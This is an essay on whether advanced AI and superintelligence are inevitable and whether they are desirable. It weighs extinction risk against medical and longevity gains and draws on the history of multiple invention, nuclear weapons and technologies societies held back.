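# Is a technology inevitable, and is it desirable? Weighing the risks of advanced AI against medical and longevity gains

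## Whether a technology will come and whether it should

Calling a technology inevitable means forecasting that it will very probably arrive by some date under every feasible policy, while calling it desirable means judging it better than a stated alternative, by some standard and for some group of people. People often argue about advanced artificial intelligence as though the forecast and the value judgement were one question. The distinction matters because the hoped-for gains include faster medical progress and much longer lives, and the feared losses include human extinction.

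Much of the argument concerns superintelligence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined this in 2014 as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" across almost every field that people care about, a definition Müller and Bostrom quote in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a weaker notion, usually meaning AI that matches or surpasses people across a range of tasks. Some writers instead mean the full automation of human jobs, so it helps to check which of the three a claim is about.

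The main fear is existential risk, which Bostrom explained to UnHerd as "ways that the human story could end prematurely". Extinction is the most obvious example, but the term also covers a permanent slide into a terrible state, such as a worldwide surveillance dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow. The fall of an empire usually doesn't qualify, because people recover from it.

Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, find experts divided over whether AGI will transform society at all and over whether the transformation would help or harm. The second question gets most of the attention. When prominent AI researchers signed a statement in 2023 warning of extinction, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, treated it as a warning from experts as a whole and proposed new global governance. Fisher and Severini object that this glossed over a deep disagreement about whether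 such AI is on the way. They call the forecast "analytically prior" to the value question. The forecast does come first in planning, since nobody needs to prepare for a machine that cannot exist, but a person can judge how good something would be without a view on how likely it is.

### Four combinations

Whether a technology is inevitable and whether it is desirable are separate questions, and answering one doesn't settle the other. Death is close to certain, but most people would rather put it off. A cure for every cancer would be welcome but may never arrive. Combining the possible answers to the two questions gives four cases, each with a natural response.

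| | Desirable | Undesirable |
|---|---|---|
| **Inevitable** | The telephone: hasten it | Nuclear weapons: adapt to them |
| **Avoidable** | Nuclear power: protect and promote it | Human cloning: prevent it |

"Avoidable" here means "not inevitable". It covers technologies that people could decline to build and technologies that might not work.

The following four examples appear in *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025), an essay from Mechanize, a company that aims to automate jobs. The telephone looks inevitable because lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical designs on the same day in 1876, so without Bell the world would have had Gray's. Nuclear weapons offered a power that nothing else could match, and several countries built them despite international efforts to stop their spread. Nuclear power had substitutes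 such as coal and gas, so the United States could nearly give it up. The world has so far refrained from cloning people.

Each placing is open to dispute. Barnett and colleagues think cloning proves little, because it has been feasible for only about one generation and would take decades or longer to give anyone a competitive advantage. On the other side, Borretti's *On Inevitability* (2026) points out that Indonesia, Sweden and Switzerland all once wanted nuclear weapons, but none of them has any. So the first bomb may have been inevitable while its spread to every country that wanted one was not, and nuclear weapons don't fit in a single box. Many people would also move nuclear power one column to the right.

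### Where people have placed advanced AI

Advanced AI has defenders in all four boxes.

Barnett and colleagues argue that full automation is both inevitable and desirable, and they deserve some credit for arguing the two claims under separate headings. They think it is inevitable because machines that replace workers will outcompete machines that only assist them, and any nation that abstains will fall behind. They think it is desirable because it would bring abundance and medical cures that could greatly extend billions of lives. They conclude that people should hasten what is coming anyway. They weigh these benefits against the loss of human work, but not against the risk of extinction. A reader who gives extinction even a modest probability could accept their whole forecast and still want to go slower.

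Elon Musk, who runs an AI developer, treated advanced AI as inevitable but undesirable in a December 2025 interview, transcribed in The Singju Post's *Doge, AI, Mars, and the Future of Humanity* (2025). He complained that people confuse what he predicts with what he wants, and said that he would "certainly slow down AI and robotics" if he could, but that he can't.

Someone who believes this has reason to adapt, and adapting can include delaying the technology. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, thinks that people cannot prevent superintelligence but can delay it, and Axios' *First look* (2026) describes its proposal to hold development back until 2040 so that the world is ready. The group's view of whether superintelligence is desirable depends on when it arrives, since it might be welcome after long preparation but not if it were rushed.

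The avoidable-and-desirable box is easy to overlook because people who like a technology tend to predict it too. The best candidate for it is *aligned* superintelligence. An AI is aligned if its goals and conduct fit what people intend and value, and nothing guarantees that the first superintelligence will be aligned. Borretti quotes the AI safety researcher Nate Soares, who calls aligned superintelligence "our best bet" for turning the universe's resources into flourishing. Someone can believe that some kind of superintelligence is bound to come but that the aligned kind depends on work that may fail, and so want to protect and promote that work. The investor Marc Andreessen's position also falls near this box, for a different reason. Fisher and Severini cite his complaint that some executives who warn about AI want regulation to shield them from startups and open-source rivals. This complaint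 makes sense only if policy can change what gets built and by whom.

People who want to prevent superintelligence belong in the last box, because they see it as avoidable and undesirable. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, launched a statement calling for a prohibition on its development. More than 50,000 people had signed by the following month, including five Nobel laureates and political figures from the left and right, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. In the institute's own polling, reported in Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, 64% agreed and 5% favoured the status quo. The prohibition would last until there was both broad scientific consensus that developers could proceed safely and controllably and "strong public buy-in", so people can sign the statement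 without opposing superintelligence permanently.

In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), some executives and researchers at AI companies describe a race that they cannot safely slow on their own, and they ask governments, rivals and outside institutions to impose restraint. The race looks inevitable to a company choosing alone, but it may not be if governments act together.

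### How ordinary speech runs the questions together

Ethan Zuckerman, who teaches public policy at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, writes in Prospect's *An AI-enabled world isn't inevitable* (2025) that because a future with AI in everything is possible, people jump to the conclusion that it is inevitable and never ask whether it is desirable. People who reason this way make two separate mistakes. They forecast badly, since plenty of possible things never happen, and they leave the question of value unasked. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, went from "possible" to "inevitable" when he told the New York Times in 2019 that "Technology happens because it is possible", a line that Obsolete's *Human-level AI is not inevitable* traces back to Robert Oppenheimer.

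Another version of the argument treats a technology as desirable simply because it is possible. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) questions whether general intelligence has been good for the long-run survival of species that have it, and concludes that creating more of it needs a better justification than "we can, therefore we should". It does not recommend a ban.

Talk of inevitability can also make it seem pointless to ask whether a technology is desirable. Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University, told the Carnegie Council that people treat AI like the weather, as if they could decide whether to take an umbrella but not whether it rains. She replies that people build AI and so have options, "starting with the option of not building it". James O'Sullivan, in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, thinks the framing serves the companies that use it, because a public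 that accepts AGI as inevitable stops asking whether anyone should build it. He may well be right about the companies' interests, but that doesn't make their forecast false, and it still needs checking on its merits.

There is some experimental evidence that how likely people think an outcome is affects how desirable they find it. Kay, Jimenez and Jost (2002), in *Sour grapes, sweet lemons, and the anticipatory rationalization of the status quo*, surveyed 288 Democrats, Republicans and nonpartisans just before the Bush–Gore election of 2000. They varied how likely each candidate's victory seemed, then asked how desirable it would be. Partisans rated both their own candidate and the opponent as more desirable when that candidate's chances seemed better. The effect appeared only among people who cared to some degree about the outcome. People also care about the outcome of developing superintelligence,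 though that is very different from an election.

Musk's own remarks moved in the direction this would predict. In a July 2026 interview with The Economist, transcribed in *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), he still saw no way to stop AI, as in December. But his value judgement had reversed. He now thought that even if a stop button existed, perhaps "we probably shouldn't press it", because the most likely outcome was abundance for all. One man's interviews can't show why his judgement changed. The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity* offers a less psychological explanation, that looking on the bright side "conveniently serves his own interests".

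When the interviewer pressed Musk on his earlier estimate of a 10–20% chance that robots wipe out humanity, he answered that in the long run everyone is dead and the universe will run down. Borretti objects to this sort of reply. He agrees that human extinction is eventually inevitable, by thermodynamics if nothing else, but argues that this has no bearing on whether to risk it this decade. He compares the reply to saying "I'm going to die someday, so why not today?"

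It is also a mistake to infer that a technology is avoidable because it is undesirable, and Borretti comes close to doing so. Against the claim that economic incentives make superintelligence inevitable, he objects that the benefits will not go to humans. By itself, this objection concerns only whether superintelligence is desirable. It affects the forecast only if the people building the technology come to believe it and can act on that belief. Des Browne (2026), a former British defence secretary, similarly argues that no state has an interest in a technology nobody can control, so all governments should in principle be able to agree on a prohibition. This argument is reasonable, but governments would have to share the assessment of the danger and trust one another to comply.

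### Ideas for weighing gains against losses

Suppose an illness leaves a patient ten years to live, and an operation offers a 90% chance of twenty years and a 10% chance of immediate death. The *expected value* of a choice is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. For the operation, that is 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 0 = 18 years, compared with ten without it. A surgeon who performs the operation hundreds of times will see an average close to 18 years, but a single patient will get either twenty years or none. A civilisation that takes a gamble once also gets a single outcome rather than the average, which is part of why some people distrust expected values when extinction is a possible outcome.

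The ten years without the operation are the *baseline*, meaning what would happen without the choice being judged. The baseline has its own risks. A patient who refuses surgery is still ill, and without superintelligence, people will still die of cancer and old age and face the risk of pandemics and nuclear war. The baseline also depends on the forecast, because if other developers would build the technology anyway, the baseline for one company's decision already includes it.

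Years of life also differ in quality. Health economists use the *quality-adjusted life year*, or QALY, which weights each year by the patient's health, from 1 for full health to 0 for a state as bad as death. If the untreated patient's ten years are worth half as much as healthy ones, the baseline is 5 QALYs. If the years after surgery are worth 0.9 each, the operation's expected value is 18 × 0.9 = 16.2 QALYs.

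The *mortality rate* is the chance of dying in a given year. If it stayed at a constant *m* for life, the chance of surviving *n* years would be (1 − *m*)ⁿ, and adding these chances over all years would give a life expectancy of 1/*m*. A constant rate of 1% a year gives an average life of 100 years, and 0.1% gives 1,000. In reality, the risk of death climbs steeply through adulthood. The formula describes people who have stopped ageing and die only of accidents, violence and whatever diseases remain, which is why it matters for arguments about very long lives.

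A complete judgement about building advanced AI has to cover which policies are feasible, what each would lead to compared with the baseline, for whom (people alive today, or also those who may exist later), and how certain the answers are. Most of the positions above omit part of this. Barnett and colleagues discuss feasibility at length but don't address the chance of extinction. The call for a prohibition sets a standard of certainty and a requirement for public consent, but it doesn't estimate how many lives might be lost if medical advances are delayed. On certainty, Fisher and Severini report that Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited researchers in the field, attributes the split between optimists and pessimists more to temperament than to technical disagreement, and says of his own worry that he is "mildly depressed".

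## What it can mean to call a technology inevitable

Someone who calls a technology inevitable may mean only that it is physically possible, or that somebody will invent it eventually. Often they also mean that it will arrive by a certain date, in a certain form or from a certain maker, or that people will use it widely. Each claim needs its own evidence, because some may be true of a technology while others are false. Nuclear weapons are a good test case because each claim can be checked against eighty years of history.

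### Nuclear weapons, one claim at a time

The laws of physics made an atomic bomb possible, and no government could have changed that. When a neutron splits a nucleus of uranium-235, the nucleus releases energy and more neutrons, which can split further nuclei. The philosopher Toby Ord (2022) graded the steps needed to turn this reaction into a weapon by difficulty. Almost every major power could have managed the easiest in under a year, while the hardest took many years of scientific work around the world or the largest industrial project in history. Ord also counts political support among the prerequisites, so a country could know that a bomb was possible and still never build one.

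Somebody would probably have built an atomic bomb eventually, since scientists in several countries understood by 1939 what nuclear fission might make possible. The date was much less certain. The United States tested the first bomb in July 1945, after wartime work that the historian Alex Wellerstein describes in *The Manhattan Project* as having an "unusually compressed timescale". The work would probably have taken longer in peacetime.

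The atomic bomb might also have been built sooner. In Scientific American's *An Alternate History of the Atomic Age*, a novelist who once worked for the physicist Edward Teller recalls a lunchtime conversation about the project. Teller thought that its director, General Leslie Groves, had made a bad decision in 1942 about how to separate uranium, and that the mistake cost more than half a billion dollars and delayed the end of the war by about a year. This is one physicist's opinion, retold decades later. But if it's even roughly right, a single administrative decision delayed the bomb by about a year, and without that delay it would have been ready in mid-1944, while Germany was still fighting.

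The atomic bomb's builder and design were also not predetermined. An Anglo-American partnership built it first, but Germany had started its own research. The bomb could use uranium or plutonium, and Ord lists two kinds of reactor for making the plutonium, one using graphite and the other heavy water.

The number of weapons has varied most of all. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025) puts the world total at about 70,300 warheads at the peak in 1986 and about 12,187 at the start of 2026. Most of the reduction happened in the 1990s. Russia has about 5,420 warheads and North Korea about 60. The decline isn't inevitable either. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) estimates that the stockpiles available for military use were roughly 130 warheads larger in January 2026 than a year before. Building the weapons also didn't commit anyone to firing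 them, and no state has used one in war since 1945.

People who disagree about inevitability are often defending different claims from this list. MIT Technology Review's *Prophets of Inevitability* (1998) argues that in technological change "nothing is historically necessary". Its example is the household refrigerator, which runs on an electric motor instead of natural gas because the electric power industry influenced consumers decades ago. This illustrates that a technology's form could have been different, but it doesn't show that people might have ended up without refrigerators.

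In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, treats the invention of powerful AI as inevitable, but treats who builds it first and, to a modest degree, how quickly as still open to policy. He writes that its creation "was probably inevitable the instant humanity invented the transistor", and thinks that if one company didn't build it, others would do so nearly as fast. But he also proposes denying authoritarian countries chips and chipmaking equipment for a few years, so that democracies can build powerful AI more carefully and still get there first.

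### A definition relative to feasible policies

For deciding what to do, the useful question is how much difference any available choice could make. A technology is *inevitable by date t* if the probability that it arrives by *t* stays at 95% or more under every feasible policy. In symbols, if *F* is the set of feasible policies, then

P(arrival by *t* | *p*) ≥ 0.95 for every policy *p* in *F*.

The 95% threshold is a convention, and a reader could use 90% or 99% instead. A technology is avoidable if at least one feasible policy brings the probability below the threshold, so the verdict depends on the most restrictive policy in the set.

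Suppose superintelligence has a 99% chance of arriving by 2045 by default, a 95% chance if some countries impose national limits, and a 50% chance under an international treaty. Superintelligence is then inevitable by 2045 if national limits are the strictest feasible policy, but not if the treaty is also feasible. Two people who agree on all three probabilities can still disagree about whether superintelligence is inevitable, because they disagree about whether the treaty is feasible.

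This makes inevitability a stronger claim than a confident forecast. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 70% chance that governments do nothing new, a 28% chance that they adopt national limits and a 2% chance that they agree on the treaty. The overall probability of superintelligence by 2045 is then

0.70 × 0.99 + 0.28 × 0.95 + 0.02 × 0.50 = 0.969,

or about 97%. That sounds like inevitability, but most of the confidence comes from expecting governments not to sign. If they could sign, they could cut the probability to 50%.

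"Feasible" therefore has to mean something between "physically possible" and "likely". If every physically possible policy counted as feasible, no technology would be inevitable, since everyone could stop working on it. If only the policies governments will in fact adopt counted, almost anything that is going to happen would be inevitable. A reasonable middle position is to call a policy feasible if the people concerned have the means to adopt and enforce it, and would have a real chance of success if they tried. People can still disagree about which policies qualify. Amodei would not count a treaty as feasible, because he sees no way to convince authoritarian countries to stop when AI is so valuable and there is no "meaningful enforcement mechanism". Des Browne presumably would, since he thinks governments could agree on a prohibition. They could settle much of this disagreement by studying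 how to verify a treaty, without discussing how capable AI will become.

The set of options also depends on who is choosing, since governments acting together can adopt a treaty and a single company can't. Whether a technology is inevitable depends just as much on the date. If the treaty only slowed the work down, superintelligence might have a 50% chance of arriving by 2045 and a 97% chance by 2100, so its arrival would be inevitable by 2100 but not by 2045.

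### Technological determinism

Many claims of inevitability rest on *technological determinism*, the view that technology develops by its own logic and shapes society more than society shapes it. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) cites the political scientist Allan Dafoe's 2015 article *On Technological Determinism* and distinguishes a strong form from a weak one. In the strong form, technology dictates how society changes, while in the weak form society also influences technology, but technical momentum still matters most.

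Both forms combine a claim about where technology comes from with a claim about what it does to people, and someone can accept one claim without the other. They might think that physicists were bound to discover how to make a bomb but that states could choose what to do with it. The military historian Alex Roland sees choice in both the creation of a technology and its use. In his metaphor, as Jedlička reports it, technology opens a door and people decide whether to walk through, but people also decided to open the door, and in modern times those who want to go through can hire others to open it.

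Jedlička thinks determinists underrate institutions, conflict and organised resistance, but grants that they draw attention to constraints that will apply whatever people want, such as the energy a machine needs. This seems fair, since such constraints limit what can be built but may still leave many possible outcomes.

If strong determinism were true, no policy could do much, so the definition above would be easy to satisfy. Weak determinism leaves the question open until someone estimates the probabilities. But a technology can be inevitable even if determinism is false, because policy might be very powerful in principle while every policy that governments could agree on is too weak.

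### The completion conjecture

In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) argues more carefully for eventual arrival. His *technological completion conjecture* is that, as long as scientific and technological development does not "effectively cease", people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. "Possible" here means consistent with physical laws and material constraints.

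The reasoning is that neglect rarely holds back a capability forever. If funders ignore one line of research, people may reach the same capability by an indirect route, or general advances in instruments and understanding may eventually make the neglected route easy enough to need only a tiny effort. Funding decisions then affect when a capability arrives but not whether it does.

Bostrom gives two ways the conjecture could be false. Some possible technology might be so difficult that people never manage it, even with unlimited time. Or people might be able to develop some technology and never do so, even though research continues elsewhere. A permanent, successful ban on superintelligence would be a counterexample of the second kind. The conjecture exempts cases where scientific and technological development as a whole ceases, such as extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation, but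 a ban on one technology would not qualify.

The conjecture gives no date, so a ban that held for fifty years and then failed would be consistent with it. Distant forecasts can still be more secure than near ones. Bostrom compares them to forecasts about a traveller whose position after one hour is hard to guess, but who will predictably have reached her destination after five. Someone can reasonably be confident that superintelligence will come eventually if research continues, but very unsure whether it will come by 2045.

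People may also obtain a capability without using it, and Bostrom adds that the consequences may depend on the order in which technologies arrive. That order could be critical for superintelligence. The conjecture implies that people would eventually learn to build an aligned superintelligence, if one is possible. But if a misaligned one came first and killed everyone, human research would end before anyone had learned how to build an aligned one.

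### Fatalism and the idle argument

Determinism is easy to confuse with fatalism. A determinist about events in general thinks that earlier causes, including people's choices, fix what happens. A fatalist thinks that the outcome will be the same whatever anyone chooses. The difference is an old one, and Cicero, in *De Fato* (translated by H. Rackham, 1942), explains it through what ancient philosophers called the *idle argument*:

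- If it is your fate to recover from this illness, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor.
- If it is your fate not to recover, you will not recover whether or not you call a doctor.
- One or the other is your fate.
- So there is no point in calling a doctor.

Cicero notes that the argument can be made without the word "fate", starting instead from the claim that "you will recover" has always been either true or false. Someone could argue in the same way that if superintelligence is going to arrive, a treaty won't stop it, and if it isn't, nobody needs a treaty, so there is no point in negotiating one.

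The Stoic philosopher Chrysippus believed in fate but rejected this reasoning. He allowed that some fated events might be simple, as when Socrates will die on a given day whatever he does. Others are complex, because they depend on something else happening. If it is fated that Laius will have a son, Oedipus, it makes no sense to add "whether or not Laius sleeps with a woman". Recovery may be complex too. If the patient gets better because the doctor comes, then "calling in a doctor is just as much fated as recovering".

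It is a mistake to conclude from "it will happen" that "it will happen whatever anyone does". A forecast that a technology will be built may rest on a prediction of what people will choose. Showing that their choice is pointless takes a separate argument that the technology would be built whatever they chose. This is why inevitability is defined using the probability under each feasible policy.

Chrysippus's reply doesn't settle every question about fate. Carneades, a critic of the Stoics, argued that if earlier causes produce every event, nothing is in our power. Since something clearly is in our power, he concluded, not everything happens by fate. Philosophers still argue about the idle argument. *On the 'standard' argument for fatalism* (1995) notes its great longevity, and *Alexander of Aphrodisias' Lazy Arguments against Stoic Determinism* (2022) defends one ancient version as a successful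 objection to the Stoics. But these disputes are mostly about freedom, and medicine still works even if earlier causes fix whether a patient calls the doctor.

### The philosophies of history behind AI forecasts

Fisher and Severini conclude that the experts disagree over whether AI will transform society largely because they hold different philosophies of technological history. They divide the experts into "transformationalists", who expect AI to change society profoundly, and "skeptics", who doubt it. Strong transformationalists consider the change certain, and weak ones consider it probable. Weak skeptics accept long-range forecasting but dispute the particular forecasts, while strong skeptics doubt that anyone can usefully forecast technology that far ahead.

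The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge was an early strong transformationalist. In 1983 he asserted that a technological "singularity", a point of runaway change, was inevitable, even though nobody could yet predict the process that would produce it. Ten years later he offered three mechanisms: accelerating progress, an "intelligence explosion" and the human desire for competitive advantage. Fisher and Severini use Bostrom as their example of the weak form because his forecast is conditional on current trends continuing and on superintelligence being feasible.

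Fisher and Severini trace the disagreement to three questions. The first is whether intelligence can exist outside biology, and whether people could recognise it if it did. The second is how much history a forecaster should use. The inventor Ray Kurzweil draws a single trend from the Big Bang to the 2040s, whereas the economist Daron Acemoglu declines to estimate AI's effects more than ten years out. The third is whether progress speeds up, holds steady or stagnates, which they model as a contest between innovations and bottlenecks. Kurzweil accepts that each technology eventually levels off in an S-shaped curve, but thinks that successive technologies add up to exponential growth. Against this view, Fisher and Severini cite work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues suggesting that research productivity halves about every 13 years.

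Facts about today's AI systems can't fully answer these questions, but evidence can still count against particular answers. The forecaster Theodore Modis, a skeptic, fitted an S-shaped curve to internet adoption in the early 2000s and expected it to level off at around 72% of people. In the United States it has since reached about 92%. The historian Henry Adams, extrapolating partly from coal extraction, predicted in 1909 that the rate of progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. Both trusted a curve too much, with Modis predicting too little growth and Adams too much.

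Fisher and Severini also suspect that expert surveys reflect these philosophies while appearing neutral. About 68% of respondents to the surveys that Bostrom used in 2014 came from conferences that the surveys' creators had run, and people who answer questions about the arrival of AGI probably already take it seriously. These are good reasons to discount the surveys somewhat, but they don't show what the respondents believed or that they were wrong.

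Their account of what transformationalists must prove seems too demanding, because it requires anyone who expects AGI soon to show that technology will keep progressing exponentially. AGI could still arrive by 2045 if progress followed an S-shaped curve that passed human ability by then and leveled off later. Their criticism is much stronger against Vinge's and Kurzweil's claims of certainty. To call AGI inevitable by a given date, someone has to rule out both stagnation and every feasible policy that could prevent it, and a trend line alone can't rule out either.

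## The evidence on whether technologies arrive whatever people choose

Barnett and colleagues, the founders of Mechanize, make the boldest recent argument that people have little say over which technologies they end up with. They expect humanity to arrive at "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order", whatever anyone chooses now. They compare civilisation to a stream running down into a valley, where barriers can only slow the water, which means people have some choice about when technologies arrive but almost none about what is eventually invented.

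### The case for inevitability

Their essay claims that people discover technologies in an order that nature sets, that they can't control where this leads, and that the full automation of work is both inevitable and desirable.

The last claim is a value judgement, and Luke Drago challenges it in *Technocalvinism*. Drago co-founded Workshop Labs, which builds AI to assist individual people, so both sides have a commercial interest in the dispute. Drago quotes Barnett's own earlier estimate, which gave a one-in-three chance that wages will fall below subsistence within 20 years and a two-in-three chance within 100, and asks how people without a living wage would pay for life-extending medicine. Mechanize answers that they could live on government support, investments or charity. That may well happen, but the medical benefits would then depend on politics as well as on technology.

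The other three claims rest mostly on history. Every invention needs earlier ones, so nobody could have built a telescope before learning to grind lenses. Barnett and colleagues think that once the prerequisites exist, invention follows quickly and often happens more than once. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same process for smelting aluminium. Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany also developed jet engines independently in the 1930s. For a recent example, Barnett and colleagues infer from the chipmaker Nvidia's revenue that enough computing power to train GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, became available only around 2020. OpenAI trained it in 2022.

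Barnett and colleagues find the same pattern on a larger scale in civilisations that had no contact with each other. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs' history had been separate from Spain's for more than 10,000 years. Yet both societies had irrigation, street grids, currency, a concept of zero, tax officials and standing armies. Similarly, vertebrates and cephalopods such as octopuses evolved camera-like eyes separately. Barnett and colleagues conclude that a problem often has only one efficient solution, which people will find wherever they face the problem.

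They argue that people can give up a technology that has good substitutes, but that attempts to block one that brings quick and overwhelming advantages will fail. Catholic monarchies censored the printing press and still couldn't contain Protestantism. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early 19th century, and smugglers took the designs abroad. The United States tried to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s and gave up within five years as the software spread online.

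They argue that full automation offers the same kind of advantage. A cleaner with a better vacuum can still clean only one room at a time, but a manufacturer could build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms.

This argument is coherent, though the part about incentives seems to me stronger than the part about prerequisites. Nvidia's revenue came from what customers chose to buy, so the computing power available in 2020 was already partly the result of people's choices. Drago lists other choices that sped AI up, including Google's decision to publish its research on the transformer (the design behind modern language models) and the donations that launched OpenAI as a nonprofit. He thinks such decisions brought general AI decades closer. Nobody can check that figure, but if he is even partly right, the date of its arrival was not fixed in advance.

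### How often people invent the same thing twice

In 1922, William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of about 150 cases of duplicated invention, and by 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton had found 261. Merton concluded that independent multiple discovery is the normal pattern in science, and that discoveries made only once are the ones that need explaining. The legal scholar Mark Lemley makes a similar claim about technology in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, writing that almost every significant new technology came from two or more independent teams at nearly the same time.

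A list of duplicates can't show how often discoveries are duplicated, because it omits those that nobody duplicated. Merton's 261 cases would be overwhelming evidence if there had been 300 discoveries, and almost none if there had been three million. People who compile such lists also draw on the inventions they have heard of, which are the famous ones.

In *How common is independent discovery?*, the economist Matt Clancy looked for studies that measure what share of research is independently duplicated. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2% said that someone had already beaten them to the result they were working on. If researchers are on average halfway through a project, the chance of being beaten over a whole project is about 2.5%. Among structural biologists, who keep unusually complete records, more than one team independently worked out 2.9% of the protein structures submitted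 between 1999 and 2017. The rate for patents is far lower, at 0.02%. The US patent office decided 1,329 disputes over who had invented something first, compared with about 6.3 million successful applications.

An idea can be inevitable even if nobody else discovers it at the same time. If Einstein had died in childhood, someone else might have found relativity ten years later. Clancy therefore supposes that a researcher drops an ordinary idea and that each year there is a 3% chance that somebody else publishes it. The chance that it is still unpublished after 20 years is then 0.97²⁰, or 54%. With a 2% yearly chance, it is 67%.

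Patent rejections give another rough estimate. Examiners later used about 14% of a large sample of US patents as grounds to reject someone else's application as not new. Clancy estimates that at most 57% of such rejections caused the application to fail, and 0.14 × 0.57 is about 0.08, so people reinvented perhaps 8% of patented inventions within a decade. He doesn't put much weight on this number. It could be too low, because inventors who find an existing patent usually stop work, or too high, because some of the rejected applicants were copying.

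Major inventions look very different. In *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (2025), Brian Potter, who writes about the history of technology, looked for other inventors of around 190 inventions made between 1800 and 1970 and listed on a Wikipedia timeline. He found some kind of plausibly independent duplicate for 105 of them, or 55%. That count includes failed attempts and workable ideas on paper, such as the transistor that Julius Lilienfeld patented in 1926 and probably could not have built. If only successes and near-successes count, the number falls to 72, or 38%. The overall rate barely changed over the period.

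The most likely reason for the gap between Clancy's figures and Potter's is that important problems attract more people. In structural biology, the most popular group of related proteins drew almost 50 times as many submissions as the typical group. Proteins that several teams solved also earned more citations, 26 over five years compared with 17 for the rest. If the yearly chance of rediscovering an important idea is 10% instead of 3%, the chance that it stays undiscovered for 20 years drops from 54% to 12%. Clancy suggests that if knowledge developed again from the start, the major ideas would be much the same but the minor ones would differ.

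He worries most about ideas whose importance becomes clear only after they are discovered, since few people look for them. Potter's list includes some of these, such as electrical induction, and its rate of duplication is still high, though he calls this weak evidence. The worry doesn't apply to advanced AI, because many well-funded groups already know how valuable it would be.

Potter started from inventions that somebody made, so his count necessarily omits any technology that people could have invented but never did. Inventions also don't always come quickly once they are possible. The blog (Roughly) Daily quotes Potter on the maser, a forerunner of the laser, whose scientific and technical ingredients existed for decades before the physicist Charles Townes combined them.

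Duplicate inventions are also limited evidence about whether policy can stop a technology. Suppose five companies are working on a technology, and each has an independent 20% chance of completing it in any given year. The chance that at least one succeeds that year is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. If one company quits, the chance falls only to 59%, but a rule that cuts all five companies' chances to 2% each lowers it to about 10%. Elisha Gray's work shows that the telephone would have arrived even if Bell had dropped out, but not what would have happened under a rule that stopped both men, because nobody tried one. Even the strict rule leaves a 64% chance that some company succeeds within ten years, so it delays the technology but doesn't permanently prevent it.

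### Societies that developed apart

Drago disputes the comparison between the Aztecs and the Spanish. Barnett and colleagues count the wheel among the technologies that separate civilisations all developed. Mesoamericans put wheels on children's toys but not on carts, even though the Maya built raised roads, one of them more than sixty miles long. Historians often explain this by the lack of suitable draught animals. Drago replies that people could have pushed handcarts, and that the Incas had llamas but loaded cargo on the animals' backs. The wheel partly supports each side, since people invented it more than once but didn't always use it widely.

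His other examples are technologies that disappeared or never appeared. Greeks built a geared astronomical calculator in the second century BC, and nobody made anything as complex until at least the fourteenth century AD. Builders lost the recipe for Roman concrete for nearly two thousand years. Large parts of Africa, Asia and the Americas never developed states and organised themselves in other ways.

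These cases are strong evidence against the idea that every society must pass through the same stages in the same order. They are weaker evidence against the idea that a technology today will eventually arrive whatever people choose. The Aztecs could do without carts partly because nobody they traded with had any. In a connected world, once one inventor succeeds, others can copy the technology. But countries in a connected world can also make agreements that cover everyone, which the Aztecs and the Spanish could not have done before 1519.

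Clancy reports more recent evidence on scientists who lost touch with each other. After the First World War began, researchers' citations of work from the enemy side fell 85% from the pre-war level, and the two sides' paper titles grew less alike each year until the war ended. During the Cold War, Soviet mathematicians made advances that Americans did not reproduce for decades. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis had struggled with one problem for 20 years before learning that Soviet researchers had worked extensively on similar problems. Even so, Clancy finds no clear sign that renewed contact transformed the quality of mathematics, perhaps because the most important ideas had already crossed the Iron Curtain or been found on both sides.

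Drago's most serious objection is that nothing could prove Barnett and colleagues wrong. If a technology arrives, they can say it offered a decisive advantage, and if it doesn't, they can say it offered none. He cites the Apollo programme and renewable energy, which governments subsidised for years before it could compete, as proof that people can steer technology. Both are good evidence that people can make a technology arrive sooner, but neither is a case of people giving up something valuable. Drago also asks why Mechanize needs to recruit engineers if automation is coming anyway. This objection fails because Barnett and colleagues say they want to speed it up.

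The complaint about proof is fair up to a point, but it could be answered. Researchers would need to estimate how valuable a technology is without looking at whether people adopted it, then check whether people ever turned down a very valuable one.

### Technologies that people held back

Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts, a research group, attempted roughly this by investigating three technologies that people had strong reasons to pursue but blocked or slowed. *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (Korzekwa, 2023) draws lessons from this work, and AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates what people gave up by holding back.

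| Technology | Estimated value forgone | What held it back |
|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | Scientists and environmental groups opposed experiments |
| Nuclear power | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | Public opposition, bans and costly safety rules |
| Challenge trials for Covid-19 vaccines | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives | Ethics boards and medical norms |

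The figures are rough. Korzekwa estimates in the summary that restricting nuclear power in some countries costs tens of billions of dollars a year.

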